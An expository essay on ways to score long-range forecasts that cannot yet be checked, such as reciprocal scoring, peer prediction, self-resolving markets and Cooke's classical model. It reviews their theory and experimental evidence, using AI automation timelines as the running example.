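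It isn't obvious that forecasters rewarded for matching each other will expect careful answers from the others. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. All three answering zero is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The same is true if all three answer 100 million or 500 million.

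To rule out lazy answers, the paper assumes that Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, but not necessarily who. Everyone also believes that serious work leads to the same answer, and the prize is large enough to be worth the effort. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the serious work too.

This argument relies on a prize that requires everyone to match. But in the version the paper recommends for actual use, forecasters try to match a median, and one diligent person can't move the median of a large team. If eleven of twelve people on each team answer zero, both medians are zero, and answering zero earns the most. Organisers would need most of each team to be conscientious, and forecasters would need to know this. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues similarly that if good forecasters expect many careless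 ones, everyone ends up giving the careless answer. It half-jokingly suggests that Tetlock's books about superforecasters help by making superforecasters' skill common knowledge.

### How a shared starting point changes the answer

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model of why forecasters would report honestly. Let *θ* be the unknown quantity, such as the year in which AI automates office work. Each forecaster does some research and finds evidence *s*, which is correct on average but contains random error. More effort costs more and reduces the error. The forecaster then reports *f* and gets a utility of

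−*a*(*f* − *θ*)² − *p*(*f* − *g*)² − the cost of effort,

where *g* is the group's average forecast. The weight *a* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and *p* is the size of the prize for being close to the group. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best report:

*f* = (*a* × the expected truth + *p* × the expected group average) / (*a* + *p*).

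(The paper prints this formula without the division, which looks like a slip.)

The model assumes a flat prior, so forecasters consider every value of *θ* equally likely before doing any research. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then *s*, the value their own evidence shows. Other people's evidence is also correct on average, so *s* is the best guess about the group's average too. Any weighted average of the two guesses is also *s*, so everyone reports what their own evidence shows. A larger prize makes them research more carefully but doesn't change how they report their evidence.

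A flat prior is unrealistic for AI timelines because it treats 2050 as no more likely than the year 9000. Forecasters share a good deal of information before they begin, including the panel's median. The paper doesn't include a calculation for this case, so the one that follows extends its model.

Suppose everyone starts from a shared value *m*, and the proper weight on private evidence is *w*. An honest forecaster then believes *ws* + (1 − *w*)*m*. Now suppose everyone's report puts some weight *k* on their own evidence and the rest on *m*. In a large group the random errors cancel, so the group's average is *kθ* + (1 − *k*)*m*. A forecaster doesn't know *θ*, and their estimate of it puts only a weight of *w* on *s*, so their estimate of the group's average puts a weight of *kw* on *s*. The best report combines the two estimates and puts a weight of (*aw* + *pkw*)/(*a* + *p*) on *s*. In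 equilibrium that must equal *k*, which gives

*k* = *aw* / (*a* + *p*(1 − *w*)).

Suppose an engineer's private evidence points to 2030, the shared starting value is 2050, and each deserves half the weight. The engineer's own estimate is then 2040, but the engineer might not report it.

| Concern for truth (*a*) | Prize (*p*) | Weight on private evidence | Reported year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2040 |
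| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2043 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/5 | 2046 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2050 |

When forecasters care equally about the truth and the prize, the weight on private evidence falls from a half to a third. If they care only about the prize, it falls to zero, and everyone repeats 2050, predicts the others perfectly and collects the full prize without research. Under a flat prior, a larger prize only encouraged effort, but now it also pulls forecasts towards what everybody already knew.

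An organiser could try to undo this by moving the pooled forecast away from 2050. The right amount depends on how much forecasters care about the truth, which nobody can observe. If they don't care at all, their reports contain no private evidence to recover. Reciprocal scoring is therefore safest with people who would try to be right anyway. Karger and colleagues intend it for such people, but the payment then makes less difference.

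### Shared bias and private information

The payment does not penalise a mistake that everyone makes. If all the forecasters read the same overcautious reports and give dates ten years too late, the group's average will also be ten years too late, and nobody's prize will shrink. A forecaster who notices the mistake loses money by correcting it. If they believe the event will happen in 2035, expect the others to say 2045, and care equally about the truth and the prize, their best report is 2040.

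Karger and colleagues respond that people won't expect bias from forecasters with excellent records, and note that superforecasters were well calibrated on subjects from elections to simulated societies. This is a good answer for questions similar to those the superforecasters were scored on. But the engineer can respect their work on elections and still think they underestimate AI.

Forecasters may also hold back information that they don't expect the other team to have, such as an article in a language few people read. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members talk freely. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. With twelve people, it is 28%. If each person has only a 1% chance, a team of fifty will miss it 61% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates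 to move the median.

Under reciprocal scoring, large teams do little to bring secret information into forecasts. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model may be unable to discuss it, and the other team may have no way to find out about it. Because the employee is scored against the other team's forecast, they have a reason to leave this knowledge out of their own. For AI timelines, that knowledge could be more useful than anything in the public reports.

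### Low effort and collusion

To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest choosing forecasters who value their reputation among teammates and requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussion. Outside judges could also award prizes for written reasoning that is original, logical and factually accurate. These measures seem useful even without reciprocal scoring, since a ministry can learn more from a well-argued forecast than from a number alone. However, judges may prefer a persuasive essay to a correct one.

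Collusion is harder to prevent. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the research. The paper's remedies are to keep team membership anonymous, monitor how people reason, and use more than two teams. Organisers could also compare forecasts with those of randomly chosen individuals on other teams. *Mantic Monday 11/15* expresses doubt that this would stop a determined cheat, but adds that people can cheat in any tournament and most still work.

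Forecasters can also coordinate without meaning to. If both teams ask the same AI model for a date, they may get similar answers and earn a good prize, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

### Paying people to reveal their evidence

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks people what they have seen and lets the organiser work out what each answer implies about what others have seen. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, illustrate this inference with an example that also works for AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that automation will come early. Each forecaster has an 80% chance of finding encouraging evidence if it will, and a 10% chance if it won't. A forecaster who finds encouraging evidence should think there is a 76.4% chance that a given colleague has found some too, while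 one who finds none should put that chance at 33.9%.

The organiser asks each forecaster only whether their evidence was encouraging. If a forecaster says yes, the organiser predicts a 76.4% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will also say yes. If the forecaster says no, the organiser predicts a 33.9% chance. The organiser then scores the prediction against the colleague's answer using the Brier score, where lower is better. If colleagues are honest, a forecaster with encouraging evidence can expect a better score for truthfully saying yes (0.18) than for saying no (0.36).

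Everyone can get a better (lower) score by lying together. If they all say yes whatever they have found, the organiser learns nothing from their answers, but the predictions of 76.4% always come true and each person scores 0.06, compared with an average of 0.20 when everyone is honest. This is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to no would score 0.44.

The organiser must also know all the probabilities in the example, including the 70%, which is much of what the ministry wanted from the forecasters.

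Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gets this information from the forecasters themselves. They answer the question and predict how many others will give each answer. A forecaster's answer earns

ln(the share of people who gave it / the share people predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Forecasters also lose points for inaccurate predictions. Answers that are more common than predicted earn more, which is the same idea as in the surprisingly popular method.

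Suppose automation will come early, so 80% of a large crowd finds encouraging evidence and says yes. They predict that 76.4% will say yes, while the other 20% predict 33.9%, and the geometric mean of all the predictions is 64.9%. A yes answer scores ln(0.80/0.649), or 0.21. A no answer scores −0.37, because only 20% say no and the geometric mean of the predictions for no was 29%. Honest answers score better here because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it is more common than others realise. A forecaster with discouraging evidence, who thinks late automation more likely, also scores better in expectation by answering no.

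The proof requires everyone to start from the same prior, though the organiser needn't know it. Lehmann points out that people in published data often have very different priors. The crowd must also be large, and how large depends on that unknown prior. With only three people in the example above, Witkowski and Parkes calculate that a forecaster with encouraging evidence expects to score −0.45 for being honest about it and 0.30 for lying. Their own version makes honesty an equilibrium with as few as three people, but only for questions with two answers. The original can handle more answers, but forecasters must still choose a category rather than give a probability. Like peer prediction, it has dishonest equilibria that give scores at least as high as honesty does.

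Few people could work this out while filling in a questionnaire. Prelec suggested telling them only that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann objects that the claim could be untrue, since it depends on what everyone else does, and that people who find out may stop trusting the organiser.

Choice-matching is a method meant to be easier to explain. Lehmann's example pairs a question about how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 with one about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. On the milestone question, forecasters earn money for their own accuracy and for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. Someone sceptical about fusion should expect other sceptics to do best on the milestone, so they have a reason to answer honestly about 2100 and be grouped with them.

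Using a near question to score forecasts about a distant one fails if people who disagree about the distant question agree about the near one. Two forecasters who expect automation in 2045 and 2060 may make identical predictions for 2030. Either could then give the other's date without lowering their score.

### Money tied up in long-dated markets

Traders in a prediction market don't have to describe anyone else's beliefs, but a question about 2050 would tie up their money for decades unless they could sell their position. *Mantic Monday 11/15* considers a market on whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Even someone sure of doubling their money over eighty years would earn only about 0.9% a year, and they would have to trust that the market will still exist. Witkowski and colleagues doubted that forecasters had enough patience or trust to wait even from 2017 to 2030.

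Prediction market prices are less accurate when traders have to tie up their money for decades. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if automation arrives by 2050, and a trader thinks the probability is 60%. Their expected gain is 20% over twenty-four years, or less than 0.8% a year. At 5% interest, the contract is worth only about 19 cents to them today. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, the price can stay at 50 cents even if every well-informed trader thinks the probability is 60%.

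The same post suggests a chain of five-year markets, in which each market pays out based on the price of the next, and the last pays out based on what happens. Traders would need to trust the organisers for only five years at a time. They can already sell after five years in an ordinary market, so the main benefit, according to the post, is a larger reward for small corrections. Someone who thinks a 50% price should be 52% would ordinarily gain 4% over five years. If they could bet on which range the next price will fall into, they might double their money.

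The chain of markets still rewards traders for predicting opinion. A trader who is right about 2100 but expects everyone else to be wrong for the next five years will make more money by betting on their mistaken forecast. The outcome eventually corrects the last market, but today's traders will have won or lost their bets long before then.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasts without using the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last forecaster's report is used in place of the outcome. The final *k* forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone before them earns money for improving on the previous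 forecast.

If a forecaster changes the probability from *u* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*u*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *u*)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 20% to 30% earns 0.082 if the market ends at 40%, and loses 0.053 if it ends at 15%.

Scoring against the final forecast is more promising for the engineer than reciprocal scoring, because later forecasters can learn from the engineer's report. When someone with more information will see and believe your honest forecast, your best guess about their final view is your own current view. If you expected them to end up higher, you would already have a reason to raise your forecast. The engineer's honest belief is therefore also the best prediction of the final forecast, so the engineer doesn't need to change the forecast to 2050.

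The engineer might instead try to mislead later forecasters. Under this payment rule, two forecasts that roughly agree near 0% or 100% can earn more than two that agree exactly near 50%, so a forecaster may gain by exaggerating and drawing later forecasts toward the same extreme. The gap of *k* forecasters is meant to prevent this. If each later forecaster adds independent evidence, one false report affects the final forecast less and less.

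The number of later forecasters needed depends on how good their evidence is. If each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 21 further pieces of evidence are enough to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of a forecaster's own belief. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

Closing the market at random keeps forecasters from knowing when they no longer have a reason to be careful. If the market always closed after 121 forecasts, the last 21 people would know they were getting a flat fee, and the rest would know their pay depended on someone with nothing at stake. If it instead has a 1 in 121 chance of closing after each forecast, it still collects 121 forecasts on average, and each forecaster has about an 84% chance that at least 21 more people will follow, in which case their pay depends on their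 forecast.

Honesty is an equilibrium in this market, but it isn't the only one. Everyone could repeat the first forecast, but they would then earn only the flat fees because nobody would have improved on it. This dishonest equilibrium is therefore much less tempting than the one in peer prediction. Forecasters could also swap the meanings of yes and no, which Srinivasan and colleagues consider less plausible.

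The theory assumes that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and share a prior, and that their evidence is conditionally independent. Once you know whether the event will happen, you can't learn anything more about one person's evidence from another's. Two people who each test a different AI system might roughly meet this condition, but two people who read the same report on AI progress don't, because an error in the report misleads both of them whether or not automation comes early. If forecasters share evidence in this way, 149 further forecasts may add only as much information as a handful of independent ones. The theory of ordinary prediction markets uses the same condition to show that traders will be honest, but in those markets the outcome eventually exposes a shared error, whereas a self-resolving market pays everyone who shared it.

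Manipulation is a more serious problem when forecasts are scored against other forecasts than in ordinary markets, where traders can profit by betting against a manipulator and waiting for the outcome. Suppose an AI company wants the public to think that automation is far away and sends employees to push the forecast down. If the market paid out at its price on an announced date, the company could push the price down just before that date and even profit from doing so. Closing the market at a random time makes this harder. If ten of a hundred forecasters work for the company and arrive at random times, there is only a 10% chance that one of them comes last.

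The company could have more influence than that figure indicates, because honest forecasters in the model assume earlier reports are sincere. Ten false reports would lower the forecasts of the honest forecasters who follow, including whoever comes last. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts, so that one bad forecast matters less, and mention that organisers could put trusted forecasters at the end. The second option would protect the ministry better, but the ministry would first have to decide whom to trust about 2050.

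## Experiments with scoring against other forecasts

Researchers can test whether scoring people against other forecasters improves their forecasts on questions that resolve within weeks, but not yet on questions about 2050. They pay some people for predicting others' forecasts and some for accuracy, then compare the results. The largest such experiment appears in the paper that proposed reciprocal scoring.

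### Predicting a panel of superforecasters

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They dropped those who failed attention checks, finished in under 15 minutes or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away. The quantities included new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each one, participants gave a central estimate and four other points describing a range.

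The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. The Brier scoring group competed to be closest to the outcomes, and the reciprocal scoring group competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners by lot and told people their forecasts would not be scored. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed to be closest to the outcomes.

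| Group | People | Median error, central estimate | Median error, whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are squared distances from the outcome, scaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower is better. All the medians are negative because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise the control group's average. For central estimates, the small gap between reciprocal and Brier scoring could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but people under reciprocal scoring were clearly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001). They also spent about seven minutes longer on the survey than the control group, though they consulted hardly any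 more sources.

On the measure that uses the whole range, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03), but this may be because the Brier group gave narrower ranges, not because it knew more. The measure rewards narrow ranges, justified or not, because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and all five points. A forecaster would expect the best score from giving the same number five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

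Reciprocal scoring looks somewhat weaker when results are compared by averages rather than medians. On central estimates, its average lead over the control group was 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.18 for Brier scoring. Reciprocal scoring might be as good as Brier scoring, or it might lose a good part of the benefit. Finding out would take a larger sample.

The experiment also avoided the hardest part of scoring distant forecasts, because its questions would resolve that month. The superforecasters were competing to be accurate on those questions, so the reciprocal group's payments still depended indirectly on the outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may have assumed the panel was much more accurate than they were. That would give them a stronger reason to be honest than they would have if two similar teams were predicting each other.

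Participants may not have thought much about the panel. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far above the superforecasters' 75,000. For earthquakes, its median was 133, compared with 130 for the Brier group and 180 for the superforecasters. Most people seem to have simply answered the questions as well as they could. They had little reason to do anything cleverer, since five $100 prizes among 428 people average $1.17 each. Experienced forecasters competing for more money might work harder at guessing what others will say, and Lehmann suspects they would also be better at colluding.

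The experiment also did not test the engineer's problem of choosing between reporting private evidence and matching the panel, because few people on Prolific are likely to know something about the oil price that a panel of superforecasters doesn't.

### Two teams rank pandemic policies

In the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen people with excellent forecasting records in the summer of 2020 and paid them for predicting each other's forecasts. Over two weeks, the teams forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted one of eleven policies or one of two bundles of policies. The difference between the two forecasts is the number of lives a team expected a policy to save. The policy questions can never resolve, because nobody can rerun 2020 with a different policy.

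The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Agreement was weaker for optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. Together, they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

When the organiser pays forecasters to agree, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The teams didn't communicate, but forecasters drew on published epidemiological models and news stories that were available to both teams. No third team worked without reciprocal scoring, so the two teams might have agreed without the payment.

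The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when just under 317,000 died in the first nine months. The error for 2020 was more than twice the number of lives the best bundle was supposed to save. The ranking of bundles could still be right, because an error that affects every forecast equally disappears when one is subtracted from another. DellaVigna and Pope's online workers similarly ranked conditions well while misjudging how hard people would work in general. However, a correct ranking is not enough for a ministry that needs an accurate date.

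Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. The same study suggested that stricter mask rules did more than closing schools and universities, as the forecasters had expected. Other work found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also placed near the bottom. But they thought the stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found little evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their study was stricter than what most American states tried. That may be true, but differences in definition also make the successes less convincing. Karger and colleagues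 hadn't registered their analysis in advance, so they had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as a match.

After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. That is tolerable, but over a third of a carefully chosen group departed from honest reporting, which is the best strategy according to the theory.

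### Rare events, films and urns

Evidence on rare events is more encouraging. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tested several scoring rules on low-probability events. Scoring people against a pooled forecast made them significantly more accurate than simply asking them, and it worked about as well as the Brier score. This is promising for questions about catastrophes, but researchers can measure accuracy only on questions that have resolved, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a catastrophe that has never happened.

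Court and colleagues (2018) got a less favourable result when they asked 167 people to predict films' box office takings. People earned more the closer they came to the median forecast. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions where the researchers paid them for being close to the actual takings. Lehmann notes that the second set of questions may have been easier, and that it isn't clear how well participants understood what they were paid for. Karger and colleagues point out that the study also had no control group.

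In theory, traders in a self-resolving market might ignore the question and bet on each other's opinions. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, expected that traders might instead take the question at face value and bet on the answer, because the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed.

In one experiment, six people estimated the share of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, three traded in an ordinary market that paid according to the true share, and three traded in a market that paid according to its own closing price. Every minute, each trader learned the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. The markets closed at a random moment after the fifth draw.

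The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all the difference came from the ninth round, in which 28% of the balls were black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. In interviews two days later, only four of the six traders could clearly explain how the two markets differed. One of the four said they traded the same way in both because they couldn't see what else to do.

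Lehmann describes two larger trials. In one from 2020, self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but a very large share of participants failed a test of the rules, and people who think they are in an ordinary market will behave as if they were. The other trial, with 78 people, found three kinds of self-resolving market slightly worse than an ordinary one. None of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any market to collect.

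An urn experiment is also an unusually favourable test, because each trader gets separate evidence that is right on average and no company is trying to move the price.

### Whether people understand the rules

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that governments, businesses and scientists shouldn't adopt them yet. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Lehmann blames the schemes' complexity, since a payment can't change people's behaviour as intended if they don't understand how to earn it. Many participants also knew too little for any incentive to help, and Lehmann counts six cases in which they did barely better than random guessing.

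Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum followed Prelec's suggestion and only assured people that honesty would be rewarded. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people whose donations were real gave away 44% of their earnings, while people who faced a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%. Adding the assurance to the hypothetical choice lowered that figure to 47%. The result shows that people respond to the assurance, but it provides little evidence about the formula, which could have been replaced by almost any other without participants noticing.

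People who understand a scheme may learn to exploit it. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game many times and showed them what each combination of answers would pay. The players soon settled on false answers that earned more than the truth. A control group paid a flat fee was more honest. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and it favoured the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort, unlike forecasting when AI will automate office work.

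Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran a better test of effort and explained their payments in full. Participants had to say which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from the right box. They did the most tasks when betting on the right answer, fewer when betting on other people's answers, and fewest with no incentive. Those who did more tasks were more accurate. Together with the extra minutes people spent in the Prolific experiment, this is fairly good evidence that scoring people against others' answers makes them work harder, although scoring against the truth may do so more reliably.

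### Choosing forecasters before questions resolve

An organiser can also use these scores to decide whose forecasts to trust, without paying anyone for their score. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) proposed scoring forecasts on resolved questions against the outcome and forecasts on open questions against a pooled forecast, then combining the two. Lehmann reports that when they applied this to two past tournaments, the combined score predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their track records alone did. The combined score helped most early, when few questions had resolved.

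Closeness to the pooled forecast barely predicted accuracy in one of the two tournaments, but in the other it predicted accuracy extremely well, and for much of the time better than the track record did. Lehmann found no explanation in the paper for the difference. An organiser starting a new tournament on AI would have no way to know which of the two it would resemble.

Wang and colleagues (2021) ranked forecasters in old data sets using five ways of comparing people's answers, dropped the bottom 90% and pooled the forecasts of the rest. This slightly improved accuracy in many of the data sets, including the Good Judgment Project's, and all five methods did about equally well.

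The forecasters in both studies didn't know they would be scored this way. If they knew that staying close to the crowd would get them onto the ministry's panel, some would move closer to it, and the scores would become less informative. If most people's dates for AI are too late, removing the forecasters furthest from the crowd would exclude the engineer who expects automation by 2030.

### Who predicted others well in the XPT

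In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used these scores on questions that will take decades to resolve. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers. They forecast the risk of disasters up to 2100, and the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

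The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That skill may not carry over to predicting the risks themselves, so the result does not establish that better forecasters were less worried or that the risks are lower than the average participant thought.

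The pattern could also arise if nobody had any insight into the risks. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median probability of an AI catastrophe is 3%, and everyone's guess at that median falls a quarter of the way from the median to their own belief. Someone who believes 1% will guess 2.5% and miss by half a percentage point. Someone who believes 30% will guess 9.75% and miss by almost seven points. The first person looks far more perceptive, but only because their belief is closer to the group's. Since nobody can go below zero, the people furthest from a low median will nearly all be those who think the risk is high. In a group with a median of 30%, the same habit would make the worried participants look perceptive.

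Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range ones weren't. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That would be a reason to discount these participants' long-range forecasts, though they could misjudge how worried other people are and still be right about AI.

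The mix of participants could also have produced part of the pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. If superforecasters were also better at predicting other people's forecasts, perhaps because they had more practice with tournaments, low estimates and accurate predictions would be correlated in the XPT as a whole even if they were unrelated within each group.

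Resolved questions partly test whether the people who predicted others well gave low estimates because they understood the world better. If so, people who did well on the short-run questions should also have given low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. This result is not conclusive, because judging a risk over eighty years may take different skills from forecasting the next two. But it removes the most obvious reason for treating the scores for predicting others as evidence of insight into the world, and the habit of assuming that others agree is enough to explain those scores.

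In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues advise treating scores based on other people's forecasts "warily, as imperfect proxies", and trusting them only when they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be checked. By that standard, the ministry could reasonably use reciprocal scoring to encourage its forecasters to work more carefully, and could give the scores a little weight in choosing whom to consult. It has no good evidence that either step would make a forecast for 2050 more accurate. Lehmann describes one study that set out to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but every group in it did worse than random guessing. The XPT includes questions for 2030 and 2050 as well as short-run ones, so in a few years the institute should be able to check whether the people who were best at predicting their colleagues' forecasts in 2022 were also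 best at predicting events in 2030.

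## Test questions and early indicators as substitutes for the outcome

A ministry that does not want to rely on forecasters' opinions of each other can test the forecasters against facts. It can check their answers to other questions and watch for events in the next few years that would make the distant outcome more or less likely.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts first answer test questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 is giving a 5% chance that the true value is below 20, a 45% chance that it is between 20 and 50, and so on.

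Each expert gets two scores. The first measures calibration. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into the four intervals. Let *pᵢ* be these shares and *sᵢ* the shares that actually fall there on *N* test questions. The mismatch is

2*N* × the sum of *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance (approximated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). The second score, information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. If interval *i* takes up a share *rᵢ* of the scale of plausible answers, the information score is the sum of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

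Suppose three experts answer ten questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Usual 90% range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 34% |
| Second | 40 to 60 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Third | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |

The second expert gets the most weight because their ranges are a third as wide as the first expert's and still contain most of the true values. The third expert's ranges miss six times out of ten. Narrow ranges can't make up for calibration that bad, so this expert would get less than 1% of the weight even without a cutoff. In actual studies, the organiser usually picks the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast its best score on the test questions.

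*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts did badly enough that a statistical test at the usual 5% threshold would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

### How much the weights help

Researchers can rarely check the classical model on the questions it is meant for, because they turn to experts when nobody can observe the answer. They set the weights using some of the test questions and score the pooled forecast on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the test questions in each study to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.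 In a larger set of studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries.

The performance-weighted forecasts did better than the equally weighted ones mainly because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was slightly worse, 0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The ministry can do little with a forecast that automation will arrive between 2028 and 2090, so narrower ranges would help, but only if they stay reliable on the question it cares about.

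For single best estimates, the weights matter less than how the organiser pools the forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted forecast's. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights removed most of that excess, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the correct answer was 200. Pooling their distributions gave a median close to 200, whether the weights were equal or performance-based. An organiser who asks for full distributions and skips the test questions would therefore get much of the benefit at far less expense.

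Earlier tests were also less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen looked at 14 studies and found performance weights ahead in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers left out one question at a time. Cooke argues that this is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the pooled forecast for that same question. This is a good objection, although much of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators.

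Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts who do well on ten or fifteen questions are just lucky. They shuffled the answers in each study among its experts 1,000 times, so that each made-up expert had a mixture of real people's answers. Shuffling spreads the mistakes of a few poor experts over everyone and tends to spoil the good experts' scores. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Differences in skill seem real in most panels, though perhaps not in a fifth of them.

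### Ice sheets and the choice of test questions

In 2018, a panel of 20 experts used the classical model to forecast how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels by 2100. The experts' forecasts were weighted by their answers to 16 test questions, and the organisers spent more time agreeing on the best set of questions than writing them. Cooke and colleagues later recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight of the 20 experts ever got any weight, and seven of those eight had all the weight with some sets of questions and none with others. Leaving out three test questions could therefore change which expert's judgment determined the forecast for 2100. Cooke and colleagues say that tests on held-out questions support the method in general but don't validate any particular set of weights. An organiser worried about this could use weights halfway between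 the model's and equal weights.

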